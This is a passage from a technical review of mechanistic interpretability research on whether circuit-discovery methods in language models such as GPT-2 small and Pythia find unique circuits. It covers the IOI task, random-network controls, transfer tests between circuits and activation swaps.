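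This measure is very strict. If the model had a core of 100 edges and each run had a 90% chance of finding each one, only about 12 would appear in all 20 runs. Random circuits of this size would have no edge in common after 20 runs, and together they would cover about 15,000 edges. The real circuits together covered 6,560 edges without the penalty and 7,382 with it, so they vary a lot, but within a limited part of the network.

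Other methods gave more consistent circuits, depending on what they had to reproduce. The table shows results for IOI.

| Method | Average size | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning, trained to match the model's full output distribution | 499 | 226 | 787 |
| Edge Pruning, trained only on the task's answers | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| ACDC, resampling ablation | 353 | 174 | 608 |
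| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| DiscoGP | 987 | 20 | 6,560 |
| DiscoGP with the overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |

The number of runs affects the last two columns, so the safest comparisons are between versions of the same method. When Edge Pruning had to match the full distribution, 45% of an average circuit appeared in every run, compared with 11% when only the answers counted. For ACDC, the share was 49% under resampling and 14% under zero ablation.

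Chen and colleagues interpret the Edge Pruning result as a false sign of stability. They think that matching the full distribution forces the circuit to keep edges that have little to do with the task. That may be true of some edges, but we would also expect this result if a stricter criterion ruled out circuits that pass a two-way choice. At least part of the variety comes from testing only which of two names the circuit makes more likely.

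### Why a failing complement proves little

The complement scores are hard to interpret. Circuit A's complement contains 93% of circuit B's edges, all but the 96 that the two circuits share, and circuit B can do the task perfectly. Yet the complement chooses the right name only 46% of the time. The same is true with the circuits swapped.

One possible reason is that the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits. Another is interference from other edges, since B works when all other edges are zero, but the complement of A switches on about 30,000 of them. DiscoGP's completeness term also rewards circuits whose complement fails, so the search specifically favours edges whose removal causes that failure.

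Another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the first reason. All 20 circuits found with the penalty share three edges, and removing just these three from the full model reduced its accuracy from 100% to 31%. The complement of any circuit that includes them is therefore likely to fail, whatever the circuit's other thousand edges do.

If a circuit's complement fails at the task, the rest of the network can't do the task without at least some part of the circuit. The circuit may still leave out something relevant, and another circuit may also be able to do the task. The test can detect a second copy of the circuit if the two copies are fully separate, but it can miss the redundancy if they share even a few essential edges.

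A more informative test would remove only the 1,062 edges that belong to A but not to B. If the model still did the task, most of A would not be necessary for it. The original completeness criterion, which involves removing many different sets of units, is also stricter.

An accuracy of 31% means that the damaged model prefers the wrong name on most sentences, so it still distinguishes the two names. The independence test that Shi and colleagues proposed checks for this kind of remaining information.

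### A circuit with three edges

The three edges can do much of the task alone. With everything else set to zero, they choose the right name 86.7% of the time. They form a single path:

1. from the input to the first MLP block
2. from that block to the value input of head 10.7, which determines what the head copies
3. from head 10.7 to the output.

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover head in the published IOI circuit, so it lowers the logit of the correct name in the intact model.

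The likely explanation is that zero ablation changes what the head does. The removed edges include the inputs that determine where the head attends, so it should attend equally to every word. It then lowers each name's logit once per occurrence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher logit. If so, the circuit gets the answer by counting names, using a head that normally does something else. Comparing the head's attention in the circuit and in the intact model would test this.

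Chen and colleagues used the three edges to argue that no part of the network is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, which is puzzling, because cutting a single edge already breaks the path. The rest of the model was still running in this experiment, so it does not show that the three-edge circuit would still work without one of its edges. With an edge missing, that circuit would have no input or no output.

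When the researchers prohibited all three edges, DiscoGP found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. It succeeded only after they split the sentences by the order of the names. This split makes the task much easier because the right answer is always the first name mentioned in one group and always the second in the other, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name is repeated. The result therefore does not show that the model can do the full task without these edges.

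### The argument from counting subsets

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. It rests on three assumptions:

- The contributions of the edges to the output approximately add up.
- On every prompt, the full model's top answer leads by at least a fixed margin.
- The logits of the circuits in question differ from the full model's by less than half of this margin.

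The argument compares the number of possible circuits with the number of results they can produce. Take all circuits with $s$ of the network's $E$ edges, and record $D$ numbers for each, such as its total contribution to the logit difference on each of $D$ prompts. Divide the range of each number into intervals of width $\delta$. If there are more circuits than combinations of intervals, at least two circuits must fall into the same combination, so their results differ by at most $\delta$ on every prompt. When no edge contributes more than $B$, this is certain if

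$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}.$$

If there are enough circuits, a further count shows that some pair of matching circuits must also have little overlap.

For example, GPT-2 small has about 10<sup>1937</sup> circuits with 1,000 edges. Suppose no edge contributes more than 0.1 logits and a difference of one logit is acceptable. The right-hand side is then 201<sup>*D*</sup>, so the argument guarantees that two circuits match on up to 841 prompts. The formal proof uses a coarser graph, with only 156 edges for GPT-2 small, so its guarantee covers far fewer prompts. IOI has far more than 841 possible sentences, and two circuits that match on one sample may differ on the next.

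A more serious gap is that the counting shows only that two circuits resemble each other, and both could be equally useless. Their resemblance to the model comes from the third assumption, which is a large part of what the argument needed to prove. The first assumption, that contributions add up, is also doubtful for such small circuits. It may hold when the network changes slightly, but these circuits leave out about 97% of its edges.

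The argument makes it plausible that many sets of edges fit the same data. But with so many possible sets, some may fit a few hundred prompts by coincidence, without corresponding to anything the model normally does.

### Whether training the mask creates the function

Training a mask is a form of learning. The model's weights stay fixed, but the search can choose among 10<sup>1937</sup> sets of edges. Zero ablation gives the search even more freedom, because it puts the remaining units into conditions that never occur in the intact model. High accuracy under zero ablation cannot establish Chen and colleagues' claim that both of their circuits are active during normal operation, and the three-edge circuit is a likely counterexample.

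One way to check is to run the same method on a network that has learned nothing, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon.

1. Run the method on the trained network and record a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as the accuracy of a circuit with 1,000 edges.
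2. Replace the network's weights with random ones and repeat the whole procedure, including any mask training.
3. Do this $B$ times and calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least } T_{\text{obs}}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applied the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, rather than to circuits. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, recognised the sentiment of film reviews much more accurately than guessing. But they were not significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 random versions of the network. Random layers preserve a lot of information about the input, and a probe can learn to recognise sentiment from it.

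The same test should be applied to mask training. If masks trained on versions of GPT-2 small with random weights also reached 100% on IOI, the accuracy of circuits A and B would not be evidence of how the trained model does the task. If they stayed near 50%, the trained weights would matter, but the mask could still be combining trained parts in a way the full model doesn't.

A second control would keep the trained model but reverse the task, so that the masked model has to output the repeated name, which GPT-2 small does not normally do. If DiscoGP found an equally small and accurate circuit for the reversed task, that would show that the search can build functions the model does not normally perform.

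Work that leaves most of the model intact gives better evidence of redundancy. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2 7B in which several parallel pathways wrote the answer. Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each flip an answer, mostly when the model's confidence was low. Neither result suggests that a model has thousands of independent circuits for one task.

### Does it matter if several circuits pass?

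Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation doesn't need to be unique, as long as it helps people predict or control the model. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

The comparison is imperfect because the two formulations agree on every experiment, while two circuits may agree only on the tests already run. In the model with units A and B, for example, the circuits {A} and {B} make the same predictions until an experimenter sets one of the units to 1.

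Someone who knows only about A can predict that model's output perfectly but cannot change it by switching A off. Controlling a model can therefore require knowing every sufficient circuit, even when predicting its output does not. For IOI in GPT-2 small, however, removing either of Chen and colleagues' circuits stops the behaviour, although they did not measure what else this damages.

Claims that something is absent need even stronger evidence. A faithful circuit for a hiring decision may contain no information about gender while another part of the model still uses that information. Mahale studies what happens when such an explanation is included in a statement to a regulator, who may not know that other defensible analyses would have given a different explanation.

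*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that people who believe a network runs one true algorithm need identifiability most, because they need evidence that singles out that algorithm. It also warns people who care only about usefulness that a meaningless explanation can still score well on a practical benchmark without a control.

Researchers who want a unique answer need stricter criteria. Simplicity alone is a weak criterion because two circuits can be equally small, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

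They see more promise in causal abstraction, which requires the network and the proposed algorithm to respond in the same way to interventions. In its full form, the explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component. But it is hard to decide which correspondences to allow between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the correspondence can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on IOI in language models with random weights.

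The reason is similar to the problem with masks. If activations differ for every input, a flexible enough correspondence can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's variables itself. Restricting the correspondence to linear functions prevents this, but is justified only if the model stores information linearly. As training progressed, Sutter and colleagues could get a perfect match with simpler correspondences. This suggests that complexity should be part of the score, but they see no principled way to weigh it against accuracy.

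Another option is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. For circuits, these could include matching the model's full output distribution, working under more than one type of ablation, and responding as the full model does to interventions on units inside the circuit.

If more than one circuit still passes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. Nobody can list every such circuit in a large model, but researchers can search for a second circuit by penalising overlap with the first, and publish both. A reader who wants to disable the behaviour would then know that removing only one might not be enough.

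## Testing whether two different circuits compute the same thing

Two circuits for one behaviour can share almost no edges and still describe the same computation. Suppose head A passes a name to head B through a direct edge and also through an MLP block that copies the name. Either route is enough, so a greedy search such as ACDC keeps only one, and slightly different prompts can change which one it keeps. The edge lists then differ, but in both circuits A finds the name and B uses it. Distinguishing this case from two separate mechanisms requires testing what the circuits do.

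### Running each circuit on the other's prompts

In a cross-condition transfer test, an experimenter finds one circuit on each of two sets of prompts, then tests both circuits on both sets. The table shows invented results for four pairs of circuits, A and B, on a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Edges | Jaccard index | A on A's prompts | A on B's prompts | B on B's prompts | B on A's prompts |
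|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.85 | 95% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Similar | 0.85 | 95% | 52% | 94% | 50% |
| Different | 0.20 | 95% | 93% | 94% | 92% |
| Different | 0.20 | 95% | 51% | 94% | 49% |

If similar circuits can replace each other, the simplest explanation is that they implement a single mechanism. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports such a case for vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change whether it refuses a request. Smaller circuits shared at least about 90% of their edges with larger ones, and circuits for different vectors were interchangeable. A random circuit twice the size of the smallest faithful one had a faithfulness below 10%.

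If similar circuits do not transfer, the few edges that differ may be crucial. For example, two 100-edge circuits, A and B, with a Jaccard index of 0.85 share 92 edges, so the experimenter can add B's other eight to A and test again. Shared edges may also carry different information. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study in which the same IOI heads kept their roles but carried different internal signals on different sentence templates.

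If two different circuits each work on both sets of prompts, they may be two edge lists for one mechanism or two separate mechanisms. They may also share only something generic. Yavuz found that the 12 neurons for capital cities transferred very well to rephrased questions, even though they supplied only a nearly constant signal. The effects of zeroing various subsets of these neurons had a rank correlation of at least 0.96 between the original and rephrased questions.

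The best evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms is that they fail to transfer to each other's prompts, provided that each works on new prompts of the kind it was found on. Even then, a circuit may fail to transfer because it lacks edges that only harder prompts need.

Many real results fall between these cases because only one circuit transfers, as in most of the pairs that Rai and colleagues tested. One mechanism may include the other, the two may partly overlap, or one circuit may just be larger.

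### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues used transfer to test whether models use different mechanisms to copy rare and common words. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The counterfactual replaces the repeated words with random ones.

In four of the five conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the model's training data. Each band has 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths. The fifth condition, the control, draws from all four bands and picks common words more often. The researchers ran ACDC on three samples per condition in five Pythia models, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. They chose each model's threshold on the control condition, so tuning for a particular band could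 not cause differences between bands.

The next table gives the average overlap between circuits and their accuracy when only their own edges carry clean activations.

| Model | Jaccard index, same condition | Jaccard index, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
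| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped only 0.013 to 0.032 less than circuits from the same band, so most of the structural variation also occurs between samples from the same band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three samples from a band. Yet a circuit from one sample was about as accurate on another sample's test prompts as on its own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the models. The study is therefore stronger evidence that repeated searches find interchangeable edge lists than that word frequency changes the circuit.

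The averages don't show that transfer between bands was asymmetric. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% of common-word prompts right, but circuits from the two more common bands got only 71.7% of rare-word prompts right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, since the rarest band's circuits kept 3.2% of the model's edges and the most common band's kept 2.5%. Comparing circuits of equal size would test this explanation directly.

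Their main measure starts from a core of edges that occur in all five conditions. They add edges from one condition's circuit and measure the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the circuit's own condition}}.$$

In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the circuit's own condition and by 73.3 on the others, an efficiency (the second gain divided by the first) of 97%. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one point. Efficiency ranged from 81% to 97% across the models.

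The test probably added every edge outside the core, although the paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition. The gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuits in all five models, but the paper reports elsewhere that single-condition edges add almost nothing. If the test did add every edge outside the core, it is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but it does not isolate the effect of the edges unique to one band.

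### Keeping only the shared core

If different circuits implement the same mechanism, the edges they share might be enough to run it. The strict core, which contains only edges found in all five conditions, recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. A looser core, which contains edges found in at least three conditions, closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

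Redundancy can explain why the strict core fails. Suppose every working circuit needs either edge p or edge q, and three searches keep p while two keep q. The strict core then contains neither edge, but the looser core contains p and works.

Because the control mixes all the bands, the looser core could work on every band even if the bands used different mechanisms. Suppose the two rarer bands used mechanism X, the two more common bands used Y, and the control circuit contained both. X and Y would each occur in three of the five circuits, so the looser core would contain both. The transfer results make this unlikely, since a circuit with only X should fail on common words. Future studies could avoid the problem by leaving the control out of the count.

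The strict core also contains recognisable parts of a copying mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, it includes all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the word the model should copy.

### The smallest difference the test could detect

A test may find no difference because it is too weak to detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated that their test had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own condition only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

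They detected an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, statistically significant in all five models. They regard it as an artefact of resampling because it disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation reduced accuracy to near chance in the three largest models, which left little room for any advantage to appear.

Mean ablation is also inconclusive. The advantage was not significant in any model, but in the three largest it was between 4.8 and 6.9 points, more than under resampling. The results rule out a large difference between the bands' circuits, but not a small one.

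### A control with two known mechanisms

To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under the copying rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a token and output the token that followed it. Under the memory rule, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table learned in training.

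Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not memory, while ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. This confirmed, before any circuit search began, that the two rules used different parts of the model.

The researchers then ran the same circuit search and transfer tests on those six models.

| Measure | Same rule, new sample | Other rule |
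|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Transfer | 99.9% of the original accuracy | 57.7% accuracy |

The 57.7% is close to chance, because the circuit has to choose between the two rules' answers. Transfer efficiency was −0.06, compared with at least 0.81 for the frequency bands. The tests can therefore distinguish two mechanisms when one depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks. The control does not show that they can distinguish mechanisms that share most of their heads, a case that may be more common in language models.

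### The same pattern in subject–verb agreement

The researchers repeated the transfer and core tests with another 75 circuits for choosing between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. The main comparison uses three bands because only those had nouns of matching lengths.

Transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99. The edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered, on average, between 99.6% and 103.8% of the full circuits' accuracy, depending on the model. A circuit's advantage on its own band was at most 1.9 points, and after correction for testing five models, the advantage was significant only for Pythia-410M.

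Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models. This supports the view that rare-word circuits transferred better on the copying task because they were larger. The replication did not include activation swaps or a second discovery method. On the copying task, EAP-IG had selected quite different edges from ACDC, and its circuits also showed no consistent advantage on their own band.

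### One mechanism or competing ones?

Bayat Makou and colleagues call their result "phantom specialization", because the circuits look specialised but do the same thing. Chen and colleagues instead regard their two nearly separate IOI circuits as competing mechanisms that are both active whenever the model does the task. The two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu.

Transfer tests cannot distinguish between these views for IOI, because both of Chen and colleagues' circuits solve the same sentences. Each circuit will succeed on the other's prompts whether or not the two work in the same way.

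In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain that give the same output probabilities for any given input after a set delay, so no number of input–output tests at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit for about 17 trials, however, gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network.

Bayat Makou and colleagues say that only targeted ablation of several circuits could show that a model has independent pathways. For the IOI circuits, an experimenter could remove the edges found only in A from the full model, then those found only in B, then both sets together. If the behaviour survives each removal alone but not the combined removal, the model has two routes. These could still be duplicate connections within one mechanism, like the two routes between the heads in the opening example, so the experimenter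 also needs to know whether both routes carry the same information in the same form.

### Swapping activations between circuits

An activation swap can test this. For IOI, the information to swap could be which name is repeated.

1. Locate the units that carry this information in each circuit.
2. Run circuit A on a sentence that repeats "John", and store its activations there.
3. Run circuit B on a sentence that repeats "Mary", but overwrite its corresponding activations with those from A.
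4. Check whether B now answers as if "John" were the repeated name.
5. Repeat the swap from B to A. As controls, swap between two runs of the same circuit and swap random units.

If swaps between circuits work as well as swaps within one, both circuits represent the repeated name in an interchangeable form. This would favour the single-mechanism view, especially if it also held for other intermediate steps. A failed swap is harder to interpret, because the circuits may represent the same information in different directions of activation space. A linear translation fitted on other sentences could correct for that, although a more flexible one could make almost any two circuits match.

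A swap near the output can miss differences in how models reach their answers. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested three versions of GPT-2: a circuit after training meant to concentrate the behaviour, a frozen circuit of matched accuracy, and the unmodified model. Swapping the outputs of the name mover heads, which are near the model's output, gave the predicted answer in 98.5% to 99.5% of cases in all three. Swapping the signal from the S-inhibition heads gave it in 93% of cases for the trained circuit, 73.5% for the frozen circuit and 64.5% for the unmodified model.

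Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the full model's residual stream at the last token with the stream from a prompt in another frequency band. In the models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked no better. But these rates come from late layers (the last layer in two models), where the stream may already contain the answer. The swaps therefore show that the models represent the answer in the same way across bands, but they are weaker evidence that the models compute it in the same way. The models did settle on rare words at a later layer than on common ones.

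Nobody seems to have published a swap between two low-overlap circuits for the same behaviour. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They gave CodeLlama-13B descriptions such as "the peach is in Box 1", followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and asked what the box contained. They found one circuit for the object in the description and another for the object added later, each with four groups of attention heads.

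When the researchers patched heads from one circuit into the other, one group at a time, the group that links objects to boxes gave the best results, even though the circuits shared very few heads in that group. The researchers also identified which part of the residual stream carried each object's position in the text, and the part they found for one object worked equally well for the other. Different heads can evidently do the same job and output their results in the same form. But the circuits retrieve different objects, so the experiment does not test two rival explanations of the same answer.

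In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) offer a test that does not require naming the information first. They make variants of two models by changing parts outside their circuits, then compare the variants' internal activations. The score is close to 1 if a model's own variants resemble it no more than the other model does, and close to 0 if they always resemble it more.

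The test was calibrated on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sort the list and two count its elements. Scores between sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01. For IOI, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two, which matches earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

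Researchers could treat each of Chen and colleagues' two circuits as a model and apply the same test. The result would depend on whether the circuits are complete, because changing a part that matters would produce a variant with a different mechanism.
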